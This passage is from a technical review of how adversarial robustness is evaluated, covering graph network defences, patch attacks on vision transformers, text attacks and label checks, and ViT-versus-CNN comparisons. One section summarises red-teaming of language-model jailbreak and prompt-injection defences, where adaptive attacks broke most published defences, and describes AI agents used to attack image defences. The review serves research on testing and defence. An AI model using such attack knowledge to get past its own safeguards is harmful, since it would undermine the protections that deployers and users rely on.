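On average, adaptive attacks reduced the area under the curve by 40% compared with attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that published robustness estimates were roughly 40% too optimistic. This is a relative figure, not 40 percentage points of accuracy. For global attacks, the area includes only accuracy above the MLP's, so if the MLP's accuracy is 60%, a fall from 75% to 69% reduces the margin by 40%.

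Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their developers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML.

Many of the defences did badly with their published settings, so the team made the test fairer by first tuning each one to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. They also tuned the GCN, which made it a harder baseline to beat. The main weakness is that nearly all the results come from two small citation networks.

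The defences also failed in different ways. Adding edges to well-connected nodes worked best against SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. When the team tried each set of altered graphs on every model, the attack made for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases.

They published the altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. A defence that fails the test isn't robust, but passing it shows little. They note that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the test hadn't included the graphs made to break it.

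### Patch defences for vision transformers

Developers of patch defences have reported adaptive tests in much less detail. STRAP-ViT, a defence by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, looks for image tokens with unusually distributed internal values and scrambles them with a random combination of three transformations. It raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet images containing a 40×40 patch from 3.6% to 78.8%, less than two percentage points below the accuracy on clean images.

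The team then tried an adaptive attack, training a patch to survive all three transformations while looking no more unusual than the most unusual token in the clean image. They report that it lowered accuracy by "not more than 15%" from the clean baseline. They present this as a success for the defence, but it is several times the loss that the ordinary patches caused.

The true worst-case accuracy could be much lower. The paper gives no table for this test and doesn't state the number of images, steps or restarts. It reports that effective patches were very hard to find, which could mean that the defence is robust or that the search was weak. One of the transformations passes the token's values through a softmax, which might shrink the gradients, much as the softmax in attention hampered earlier patch attacks. A re-test should try a straight-through gradient for that softmax.

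Khanal and colleagues describe no adaptive test of Filtered-ViT, which smooths suspicious regions with a median filter before classifying the image. They placed their patches in the corners and didn't optimise them to survive the filter. Their 46.3% robust accuracy against four patches is therefore a loose upper bound. An attacker who chose where to put the patches and optimised them against the filter might reduce it a lot.

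### Defences for language models

Defences for language models try to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the user plants in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve such defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

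Against two defences that change the prompt, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge don't explain the gap. They chose the attack they thought most promising for each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences, and they warn against using the results to rank the defences.

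They consider the testing of language model defences worse than it was for image models a decade ago. Many developers use a fixed list of old attack prompts. Others optimise prompts with a general-purpose search such as GCG but do not adapt it to the defence.

Skilled people are still routinely better than automated attacks at breaking language models, whereas simple algorithms find adversarial images better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. In one comparison, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

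According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security tests of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy, and most leave out the false-alarm rate, without which a defence that blocks nearly everything looks excellent.

Papers that test adaptively use "adaptive" in two senses. *PIPETTE* (2026) calls an attacker "defense-adaptive" if they know how the defence works, and "iterative-adaptive" if they revise the attack after each response. An attacker can be either without being the other. Someone who knows nothing about the defence but gets a thousand attempts may succeed where someone with complete knowledge and only one attempt fails.

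Attack budgets vary just as much. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker up to 10 rounds against each defence, and *RATION* (2026) allows up to 200 runs of the agent per task. The low limits are understandable because running a full agent takes a lot of compute, but GCG uses 256,000 runs of a model to optimise one suffix. Surviving 10 rounds may show only that a defence can withstand a short search.

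### AI agents as testers

Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert time, which AI agents could reduce. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents can attack image defences. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that produces adversarial versions of the images. Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with usable code and ended up with 51 working implementations. They added 24 from a self-study course that implements real defences in clean, simple code. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images.

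Their agent worked through four tasks in order. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study at attacking real implementations, it completed them for this many of the 51:

| Task | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Run a one-step gradient attack that works | 13 |
| Run a many-step attack that works | 11 |

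The agent failed on the largest number of defences before it had begun any attack. Most often, this was because the defence altered the input with complicated Python code, which the agent struggled to convert into operations on arrays of numbers. The agent also failed to recognise correct versions of some randomised defences, because their outputs didn't match the originals exactly. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. At later stages, the agent struggled with hidden gradients, and it never found a fix when the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions. In one case it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

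In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 30% of the real implementations and 79% of the course ones. Combining several agents raised these rates to 37% and 87%. Current models may well do better than these 2025 ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attack algorithms for language models that beat more than 30 existing methods under the same computing budget.

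The agents in the first AutoAdvExBench study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so every developer could afford to run one before publishing. A successful attack is easy to confirm, but it doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because some implementations may be simplified or badly tuned. If the agent fails, that is very weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the agent may never have got the defended model to run correctly.

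*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark with 21 scenarios, uses language models to attack other language models. The attackers' success rate was 0–1% on the first attempt and 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds in which they could react to earlier replies. Some of this increase may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation, since an attack with an independent 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 15 tries 14% of the time. Running 15 attempts with an attacker that ignores the replies would separate the two effects. Pooling three attacker models found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone, so a test with a single AI attacker can miss more than half of the successes the three find together.

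### Realism, cost and the worst case

A common objection to testing with adaptive attacks is that real attackers rarely know everything about a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept this, and grant that transferred attacks are therefore also relevant to security. For example, someone who runs a spam filter may mostly care whether it stops this month's spam, and can find out by testing it on that spam.

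The objection is weaker when a developer claims that a defence is robust, because that claim covers every input within the budget and one successful attack refutes it, whatever the attacker knew. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, since developers publish papers and code and an attacker can learn from repeated queries. Even a secret defence may still be vulnerable, as many of the graphs altered to fool one defence also fooled others. Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design, so that protection doesn't depend on secrecy.

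The amount of work that adaptive attacks require is a more serious problem. Three days of expert work per defence is feasible for a developer but not for a reviewer with five papers to check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which re-tests safeguards for language models, reports that one of them couldn't be attacked adaptively within its budget. Saying so is better than running a weak attack and calling the safeguard robust. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors doesn't have the kind of security that cryptography gets from computational difficulty. They are right, but weaker protection can still help a deployed system. A defence that increases the number of queries an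 attack needs from one to 100,000 could be useful alongside rate limits, but its developer should then claim that it makes attacks harder and report by how much.

Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise because each is designed for a single defence. If one defence is broken in half an hour and another withstands three days of attacks, the second may be more robust or just more awkward to attack. Fixed suites such as AutoAttack make image results easier to compare, but no fixed suite can include an attack suited to every defence. Standardisation is even harder for language models, where Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the problems are less clearly defined.

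Adaptive and non-adaptive tests both give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the adaptive bound is usually much lower and therefore closer to the worst case. Mujkanovic and colleagues expect developers to provide the adaptive bound, which is reasonable because developers know their own defence best and can attack it with the least effort.

### An adaptive test from 2026

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing has improved since the survey of 49 graph defences. The RGDM defence trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on a possibly poisoned graph, then adds synthetic labelled nodes and edges to that graph before training a classifier. Most of the experiments attack the graph before applying the defence. In the adaptive version, the attacker has full knowledge of RGDM and uses Metattack to alter the final graph, including the synthetic nodes. A stronger variant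 also uses a straight-through gradient to get past the step that selects which edges to trust.

The table gives the accuracy of SG-GSR, an existing robust classifier, with and without RGDM. In every column, the attacker may flip edges, up to 25% of the number in the original graph.

| Graph | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive, through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8% / 79.1% | 74.8% / 77.8% | 74.5% / 76.9% |
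| Citeseer | 72.7% / 75.3% | 69.5% / 73.4% | 69.2% / 72.4% |
| PolBlogs | 87.8% / 88.8% | 84.7% / 87.6% | 84.4% / 86.6% |
| PubMed | 87.2% / 88.6% | 84.9% / 87.2% | 84.6% / 86.3% |

RGDM improves the result in every row, by 2.3 to 3.9 points under the first adaptive attack and 1.7 to 3.2 under the second. Wang and colleagues caution that this doesn't show RGDM is immune to other adaptive attacks.

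The results suggest that the attack was not well adapted to RGDM. An attack aimed at RGDM should do most of its extra damage to the model that uses it, but when the standard attack was replaced with the adaptive one, the classifier without RGDM lost 2.3 to 3.2 points and the one with it lost only 1.2 to 1.9. Part of the reason may be that the synthetic edges dilute the attacker's changes, which on Citeseer fall from 25% to about 20.6% of the edges. It is also unclear why the classifier without RGDM, which has no edge-selection step to exploit, loses exactly 0.3 points on all four graphs in the last column.

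The second attack removed about a fifth to a quarter of RGDM's advantage by repairing the gradient of one component. The diffusion model is a larger obstacle, and the paper doesn't show that the attack's gradients pass through it. Someone who poisons real data would also act earlier, changing the original graph so that RGDM generates misleading nodes, but the adaptive test attacks only after the nodes exist.

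The test falls short of the standards set by Mujkanovic and colleagues. It covers one family of attack at one budget rather than a range of them, and it omits projected gradient descent on Metattack's gradients, which they often found stronger. RGDM's gains may hold up under these broader tests, but they are only two or three points, so a moderately better attack could erase them.

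## Checking that an attacked input keeps its true label

If someone changes "good" to "bad" in a film review and a model's answer changes from positive to negative, the model has made no mistake. Most tests would still count this as a successful attack, because they compare the new answer with the old label. If an attack has a reported success rate of 90%, but the old label is still right for half of the successes, the model was wrong on only 45% of the inputs.

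An image usually keeps its true label when a patch covers half a percent of it. The label is less certain when the patch covers 30–60%, as in the tests of wearable patterns by Cools and colleagues, because the patch may hide the object. A patch can also add an object. When Brown and colleagues pasted a picture of a real toaster into a scene as a control, "toaster" became a defensible answer. Even faint changes to every pixel can make the original label invalid. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR10. People also failed on many of the altered images that the network got wrong, so a perfect score on that test may be impossible.

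For text, testers can check whether an attack preserves the meaning or whether it preserves the label. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) distinguishes the two. Replacing "soup" with "pasta" in a positive restaurant review changes the meaning, but the review stays positive. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

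### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues asked judges how far they agreed that an attack had preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They did not ask how "similar" the two texts were, because people may call sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They proposed that a valid attack should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70.

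The tighter thresholds cut TextFooler's success rate from at least 85% to below 15%. They also raised its average ratings on three datasets to between 3.94 and 4.18. Judges correctly told altered film reviews from real ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, left the automatic thresholds loose and had people check the results. For each attack and dataset, five annotators rated up to 100 successful examples from 1 to 4 for whether the meaning was similar, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as a pass. The "real" success rate is the reported rate multiplied by the share that passed. The table shows reported and real rates for TextFooler with two ways of measuring sentence similarity:

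| Dataset | Universal Sentence Encoder | Herel and colleagues' encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% / 20.4% | 68.3% / 30.7% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% / 27.0% | 65.6% / 45.9% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% / 41.5% | 89.0% / 61.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% / 7.2% | 87.4% / 36.7% |

The paper's abstract says that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, but the Yelp figures in the middle column imply about 92%.

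The standard encoder is poor at recognising antonyms. It gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, while replacing "good" with "tasty" gives 0.89. Herel and colleagues attribute this to its training, which relies heavily on predicting the surrounding text, because opposites tend to appear in the same surroundings. Their own encoder, which combines seven classifiers trained on labelled data, gives 0.63 for "bad" and 0.95 for "tasty". One of the seven was trained on Yelp reviews, so the encoder's large advantage on Yelp may not carry over to other kinds of text.

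Their results also suggest that strict thresholds discard many valid attacks. On short film reviews, the tightened version of TextFooler succeeded on only 0.3% of inputs with the standard encoder, while the loose version produced attacks that people accepted as valid on 41.5%. The annotators' pass mark was more lenient than the one Morris and colleagues proposed, but that probably can't explain such a large gap. The low success rates under strict constraints therefore make BERT-type classifiers look more robust than they are.

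An automatic score can be especially misleading for long texts. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), human raters judged that only 11% of adversarial examples kept their meaning, far below the automatic scores. The automatic measure, BLEURT, compared the texts sentence by sentence and averaged the results. If nine sentences score 1 and a tenth, whose meaning the attack reversed, scores 0.2, the average is still 0.92.

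Searching for an attack can make it harder to tell whether the input keeps its true label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, followed a greedy attack on four film reviews. As the attack got closer to fooling the model, similarity to the original fell and the number of swapped words rose. The researchers made closeness to the original a goal of the search alongside fooling the model. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) explores how an attacker can also target the similarity check directly. A high similarity score after a long search is therefore weaker evidence that the label still holds than the same score on an ordinary paraphrase.

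### Asking people for the label

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a benchmark by attacking models on five language tasks. They kept only examples that fooled all three of their surrogate models, and dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining text, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

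After filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11% on any task. On film reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0%. The automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples, often because an example failed to fool the other surrogate models, which doesn't show that its label changed. Of the texts that reached the annotators, around 30–40% were rejected because the annotators disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. The abstract therefore overstates what the annotators found when it says that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled them.

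The most effective attack after filtering was TextBugger, which relies on typing errors. People can usually read through a misspelling, but a wrong synonym may mislead them too. On the remaining examples, the best model's average score was 60.9, compared with 92.7 on the ordinary version of the tasks. These examples were selected because they had fooled similar models, so the drop isn't an estimate of robust accuracy on ordinary text.

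The largest of these human studies separates labels from meaning most clearly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, all at most 50 words long. The participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts:

| Attack | Correctly labelled | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
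|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |

People mislabelled 28% of the attacked texts, and the paper counts all of these as attacks that changed how people understood the text. But people mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for only about 17 points. For BAE and CLARE, the participants were close to guessing, so the attacks may have made many texts unclear instead of reversing their meaning.

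People gave TextFooler's texts the right label almost as often as the originals, although they thought the meaning was only partly preserved. For someone testing a sentiment classifier, many attacks that Herel and colleagues would discard therefore probably reveal genuine errors. BERT-Attack changes the true label much more often. It had slightly higher success rates than TextFooler on most datasets in tests by Li and colleagues, but that lead could easily disappear if only valid attacks counted.

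Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and whether people gave the right label. A small budget for changed words may therefore do little to preserve the true label. However, they balanced their sample across budgets, so their averages may differ from those of a typical run of each attack.

### Synthetic graphs with known labels

People can't easily tell by looking at a graph whether an attack has changed its nodes' true labels, and preserving the graph's overall statistics doesn't guarantee that the labels stay the same. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone could rewire a whole graph by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two random edges. Every node would keep its degree, so the graph would pass Nettack's degree test, but the neighbourhoods that reveal each node's class would be gone.

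They instead generated graphs from known rules. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Any two nodes of the same class have a 0.63% chance of sharing an edge, compared with 0.15% for nodes of different classes. The nodes' features come from two bell curves whose centres are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.

Knowing these rules, they could calculate a node's most probable class before and after an attack. No classifier can do better on average than this calculation (the Bayes classifier), so they used its answer as the reference label.

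For example, a node might have three neighbours in class A and one in class B. A same-class edge is 4.2 times as likely as an edge between classes (0.63/0.15), so, leaving the features aside, the edges favour A by 4.2³/4.2, or about 18 to 1. Nettack's usual budget is the node's degree plus two, which allows six changes here. If the attacker uses all six to link the node to class B, it has three neighbours in A and seven in B. The edges now favour B by 4.2⁷/4.2³, or about 311 to 1, so a model that switches its prediction to B is right by this standard.

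The table shows the share of target nodes for which the budget allowed such a change of label:

| Budget | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 3 edges | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, the best possible accuracy from features alone is 68.4%, and using the graph raises it to 91.7%. At K = 5, features alone allow 99.3%, so rewiring the graph seldom changes the true label.

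The 99.4% figure means that, for nearly every target, the perturbation set contains at least one graph with a different right answer. It doesn't mean that 99.4% of successful attacks are invalid. An attack may fool the model with too few changes to alter the right answer, and Gosch and colleagues found many such genuine adversarial examples. A tester could avoid much of the problem by reporting the smallest number of edge changes that fools the model, instead of only the result at the full budget.

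### Over-robustness

A model can also fail by keeping its old answer after the right answer has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. Let f be the tested model, g the reference classifier, G the original graph and G̃ the altered one. Both definitions require the model to be right at first, so f(G) = g(G). An adversarial example then satisfies

$$g(\tilde G) = g(G), \qquad f(\tilde G) \neq g(G)$$

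and an over-robust example satisfies

$$g(\tilde G) \neq g(G), \qquad f(\tilde G) = g(G)$$

A model that always answers "class A" has no adversarial examples, because its answer never changes. It would score as perfectly robust on an ordinary attack test, but it is over-robust on inputs whose true label the attacker changes from A to B.

To measure this, they compared the number of edge changes a model withstands, R(f), with the number it withstands while the old label is still right, R(f, g). Both are averages relative to node degree. The over-robust share is

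$$R^{over} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

If a model keeps its answer through five changes to an input, but that answer is correct for only the first three, 40% of its measured robustness is over-robustness.

With K = 0.5 and a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% for a graph convolutional network under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target node to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. Under Nettack, the share was 11.4%. Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy on unaltered graphs.

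Over-robustness matters when testing defences because a defence can score well by ignoring edges it should use. Gosch and colleagues found that the ordinary robustness ranking of models agreed with the ranking that accounts for changed labels when attacks were strong, but the two could differ considerably when attacks were weak. Strong adaptive attacks are therefore still useful for comparing models, even if the absolute robustness figures need correcting.

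Image classifiers have the same problem. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that classifiers considered robust made many errors when judged against the labels people gave the altered images.

### From synthetic graphs to real ones

Nobody knows the rules that produced the edges in real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness directly. On the citation network Cora-ML, they added links from papers to others in a single wrong class. For papers that originally had only one link, the median prediction from a graph convolutional network stayed the same after more than ten such links were added. They conjecture that the most resistant predictions are over-robust. This is plausible because ten links to another field would usually outweigh one original link.

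But a node's features might still justify keeping its original label. If a paper's words clearly show its topic, Cora-ML is more like the synthetic graphs with K = 5, where changing edges rarely affects the right answer. Most nodes in real graphs have few links, as in the synthetic graphs, so a budget of degree plus two is probably too large wherever the features are weak. How often that budget changes the right answer on Cora-ML is unknown.

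A more basic difficulty is that a forged edge doesn't change what the node represents. A fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster, and a model that keeps flagging the account is right. The Bayes classifier would switch its answer because it treats the new friendships as ordinary evidence, so the model would be counted as over-robust. The measure fits better when the edges reflect a real change, such as when someone takes over an honest user's account and starts contacting different people. Researchers who use the measure therefore need to say whether the attacker is faking evidence about the node or changing what the node represents.

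Testers can avoid this problem by choosing a task whose answer follows from the graph itself. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests models on counting small patterns, such as loops of four nodes, so the tester can recompute the right answer after every edge change. This removes the doubt about labels, but the results are less informative about fraud or citation graphs. *AHSG* (2024) works on ordinary graphs and tries to preserve meaning by limiting changes to a network's hidden representations. This is a weaker check because the network may represent the graph badly.

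### Whether the attacker has to be subtle

Many papers require changes that people won't notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system where an attacker would need a change to be completely undetectable, and found no compelling case. Their examples have looser requirements:

| Attacker | What has to survive |
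|---|---|
| Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers can still enjoy the match |
| A banned person walking past a face-recognition camera and guards | The disguise doesn't look suspicious |
| A spammer | The advertisement still gets across |
| A thief unlocking a stolen phone with a fake face | Nothing |

The viewers of the pirated match want the attacker to succeed, so they will tolerate cropping or a thick border. Attackers may also have easier options than fooling the model. Gilmer and colleagues note that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign or knock it over. That might cause a crash, but it would not test whether the classifier can recognise a visible sign.

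Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make the same argument about text. They rank fooling the detector, keeping the harmful message and using few queries above small changes and fluent writing. Their attack uses crude edits, such as writing "foolish" as "foo lish" or adding unrelated words at the end. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries per text, compared with 10.4% and 78 queries for TextFooler. On one spam dataset, however, it succeeded only 1.1% of the time.

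Dyrmishi and colleagues object that phishing emails and fake news have to convince people as well as get past a filter. Participants in their study suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. Crude edits may still look natural if people already write that way. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 alterations people had made in real texts. Human raters judged an attack built from these alterations better than TextBugger at preserving meaning and avoiding suspicion.

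Whether an attack has to be subtle depends on who will see the input and what the attacker wants from them. If the tester claims that a classifier made an error, the input must keep its true label, however obvious the changes are. For example, if a spammer edits an email until it no longer advertises anything, the filter is right to let it through. If the tester claims only that an attacker can achieve some goal, such as unlocking a phone, there may be no original input to preserve, and the tester should check whether the goal was achieved. Jailbreak tests work this way, so they depend heavily on the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

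## Matched comparisons of vision transformers and convolutional networks

Several early papers reported that transformers are more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons were unfair. A typical one compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with 86 million, and the two models also differed in training data and training methods. Any of these differences could have produced the result.

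To show that one architecture is more robust than another, a researcher needs two models of about the same size and clean accuracy, trained the same way and attacked equally hard. Larger models are often more robust whatever their design, and a model with low clean accuracy can show a small drop in accuracy because it started with less. Equal attack strength is the hardest condition to check, because an attack may work better against one architecture than the other.

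Training a vision transformer and a convolutional network with the same recipe may favour the model the recipe was written for. When Bai and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-S with the usual recipe for convolutional networks, its robust accuracy fell by 8.4 points. When they trained ResNet-50 with AdamW, the optimiser normally used for DeiT-S, the training collapsed. Using separate recipes, however, makes it unclear whether the training or the architecture caused any difference. Bai and colleagues mostly started from separate recipes and then changed one component at a time.

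### Adversarial training

Their two models were DeiT-S, with 22 million parameters and 76.8% clean accuracy, and ResNet-50, with 25 million and 76.9%. They tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 0.001, DeiT-S was slightly ahead, at 22.1% robust accuracy against 17.8%. At the more common limit of 4/255, both models' robust accuracy fell to zero, so the team adversarially trained them.

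DeiT-S then led by 35.50% to 26.41%. But ResNet-50 used the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while DeiT-S used GELU, a smooth alternative. With GELU, ResNet-50 reached 35.51%. The nine-point gap therefore came from the activation function, which either architecture can use, rather than from attention.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ran a similar comparison with ConvNeXt-T, a modernised convolutional network, and the small ViT. They improved the training by starting from an ordinary trained model, augmenting the images heavily and training for 300 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 50. They also replaced the step that cuts the image into separate squares with a few overlapping convolutions. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was:

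| Set-up | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Improved training | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Improved training, convolutional first step | 49.5% | 48.1% |

Better training added about 12 points to each model, more than twice the original gap between them. The final gap of 1.4 points could be due to chance, given a sample of 5,000 images. The ranking also depends on which kinds of changes to the images are allowed. Neither model had trained on changes limited by their combined size instead of by the largest change to any pixel. The final ViT-S was about two points ahead against these changes.

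Design choices within one family matter about as much. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-101 from 39.78% to 46.26% by changing features such as its depth, width and activation function. Results from one ResNet may therefore not hold for convolutional networks in general.

### Texture patches and augmentation

Bai and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained models against patches. They used Texture Patch Attack, which builds its patches from a ready-made dictionary of textures, and allowed four patches covering up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 47.7%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50.

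The team suspected augmentation. DeiT-S had trained with RandAug, which distorts images at random, MixUp, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. ResNet-50 had trained with none of them. Adding them changed its result dramatically:

| Model and augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 31.5% |
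| ResNet-50, CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug and CutMix | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S, all three | 47.7% |

CutMix training resembles the patch test, since the model learns to classify images that contain a rectangle from another image. ResNet-50's 52.4% is the best result from eight augmentation combinations, and there was no such search for DeiT-S, so it would be unfair to conclude that ResNet-50 is more robust. When both models are trained with all three augmentations, they are about equally robust.

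Augmentation did not close the gap on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, where the best ResNet-50 scored 6.3% and DeiT-S scored 12.2%. Bai and colleagues attributed this difference to the transformer's architecture. But Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found that ConvNeXt could match or sometimes beat leading transformers on tests of unfamiliar data, with "no clear winner". The transformers' advantage may therefore be over ResNets in particular, not convolutional networks in general.

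### One recipe and one image token

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe as DeiT-small (the same design as DeiT-S). ResNet-50 reached 78.79% clean accuracy and DeiT-small reached 79.85%. They attacked only images that both models classified correctly, so a difference in clean accuracy couldn't distort the attack success rates.

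They altered whole image tokens in two ways. For natural corruption they applied noise, blur and similar damage to randomly chosen tokens. For the adversarial test they optimised the pixels with up to 10,000 gradient steps, placing no limit on how far a pixel could move. The share of images on which each model failed was:

| Tokens altered | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32, natural corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
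| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| All 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

DeiT-small is more robust to damage than the matched convolutional network but much more vulnerable to an optimised pattern. A smaller pair showed the same reversal, with one adversarial token fooling ResNet-18 on 39.4% of images and DeiT-tiny on 63.3%. That pair is less well matched, since ResNet-18 has more than twice as many parameters as DeiT-tiny and is almost three percentage points less accurate on clean images.

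DeiT-small was also more vulnerable than ResNet-50 to faint changes. With one token and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the attack fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. The gap is small, but Patch-Fool found DeiT-small more robust under faint changes and less robust only under strong ones. The two studies used differently trained ResNets and different methods of choosing tokens, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

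### Moving the patch off the grid

Gu and colleagues then took finished patches and moved them sideways without optimising them again. The success rates were:

| Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.06% | 0.27% | 2.54% |
| 16 pixels | 0.31% | 8.43% | 29.15% |
| 32 pixels | 0.48% | 4.26% | 18.19% |

A one-pixel shift makes the attack almost ineffective against both kinds of model. At a shift of 16 pixels, the attack partly recovers, but only against the transformers. A transformer's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight that depends on the pixel's place within its token. A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves each pixel to the same place in another token, so its weight is unchanged and the new token gets the same vector apart from its position. A one-pixel shift instead multiplies each pixel by the weight previously applied to its neighbour.

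Gu and colleagues call the shifted patches "highly effective". This overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the rate is about a seventh of the original 61.5%, but is more accurate for DeiT-tiny.

These tests show that a finished patch is fragile, but they don't show that an attacker needs to align it with the tokens. When Gu and colleagues optimised a patch at a random position, it still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images, even though a patch placed this way usually covers four tokens only partly.

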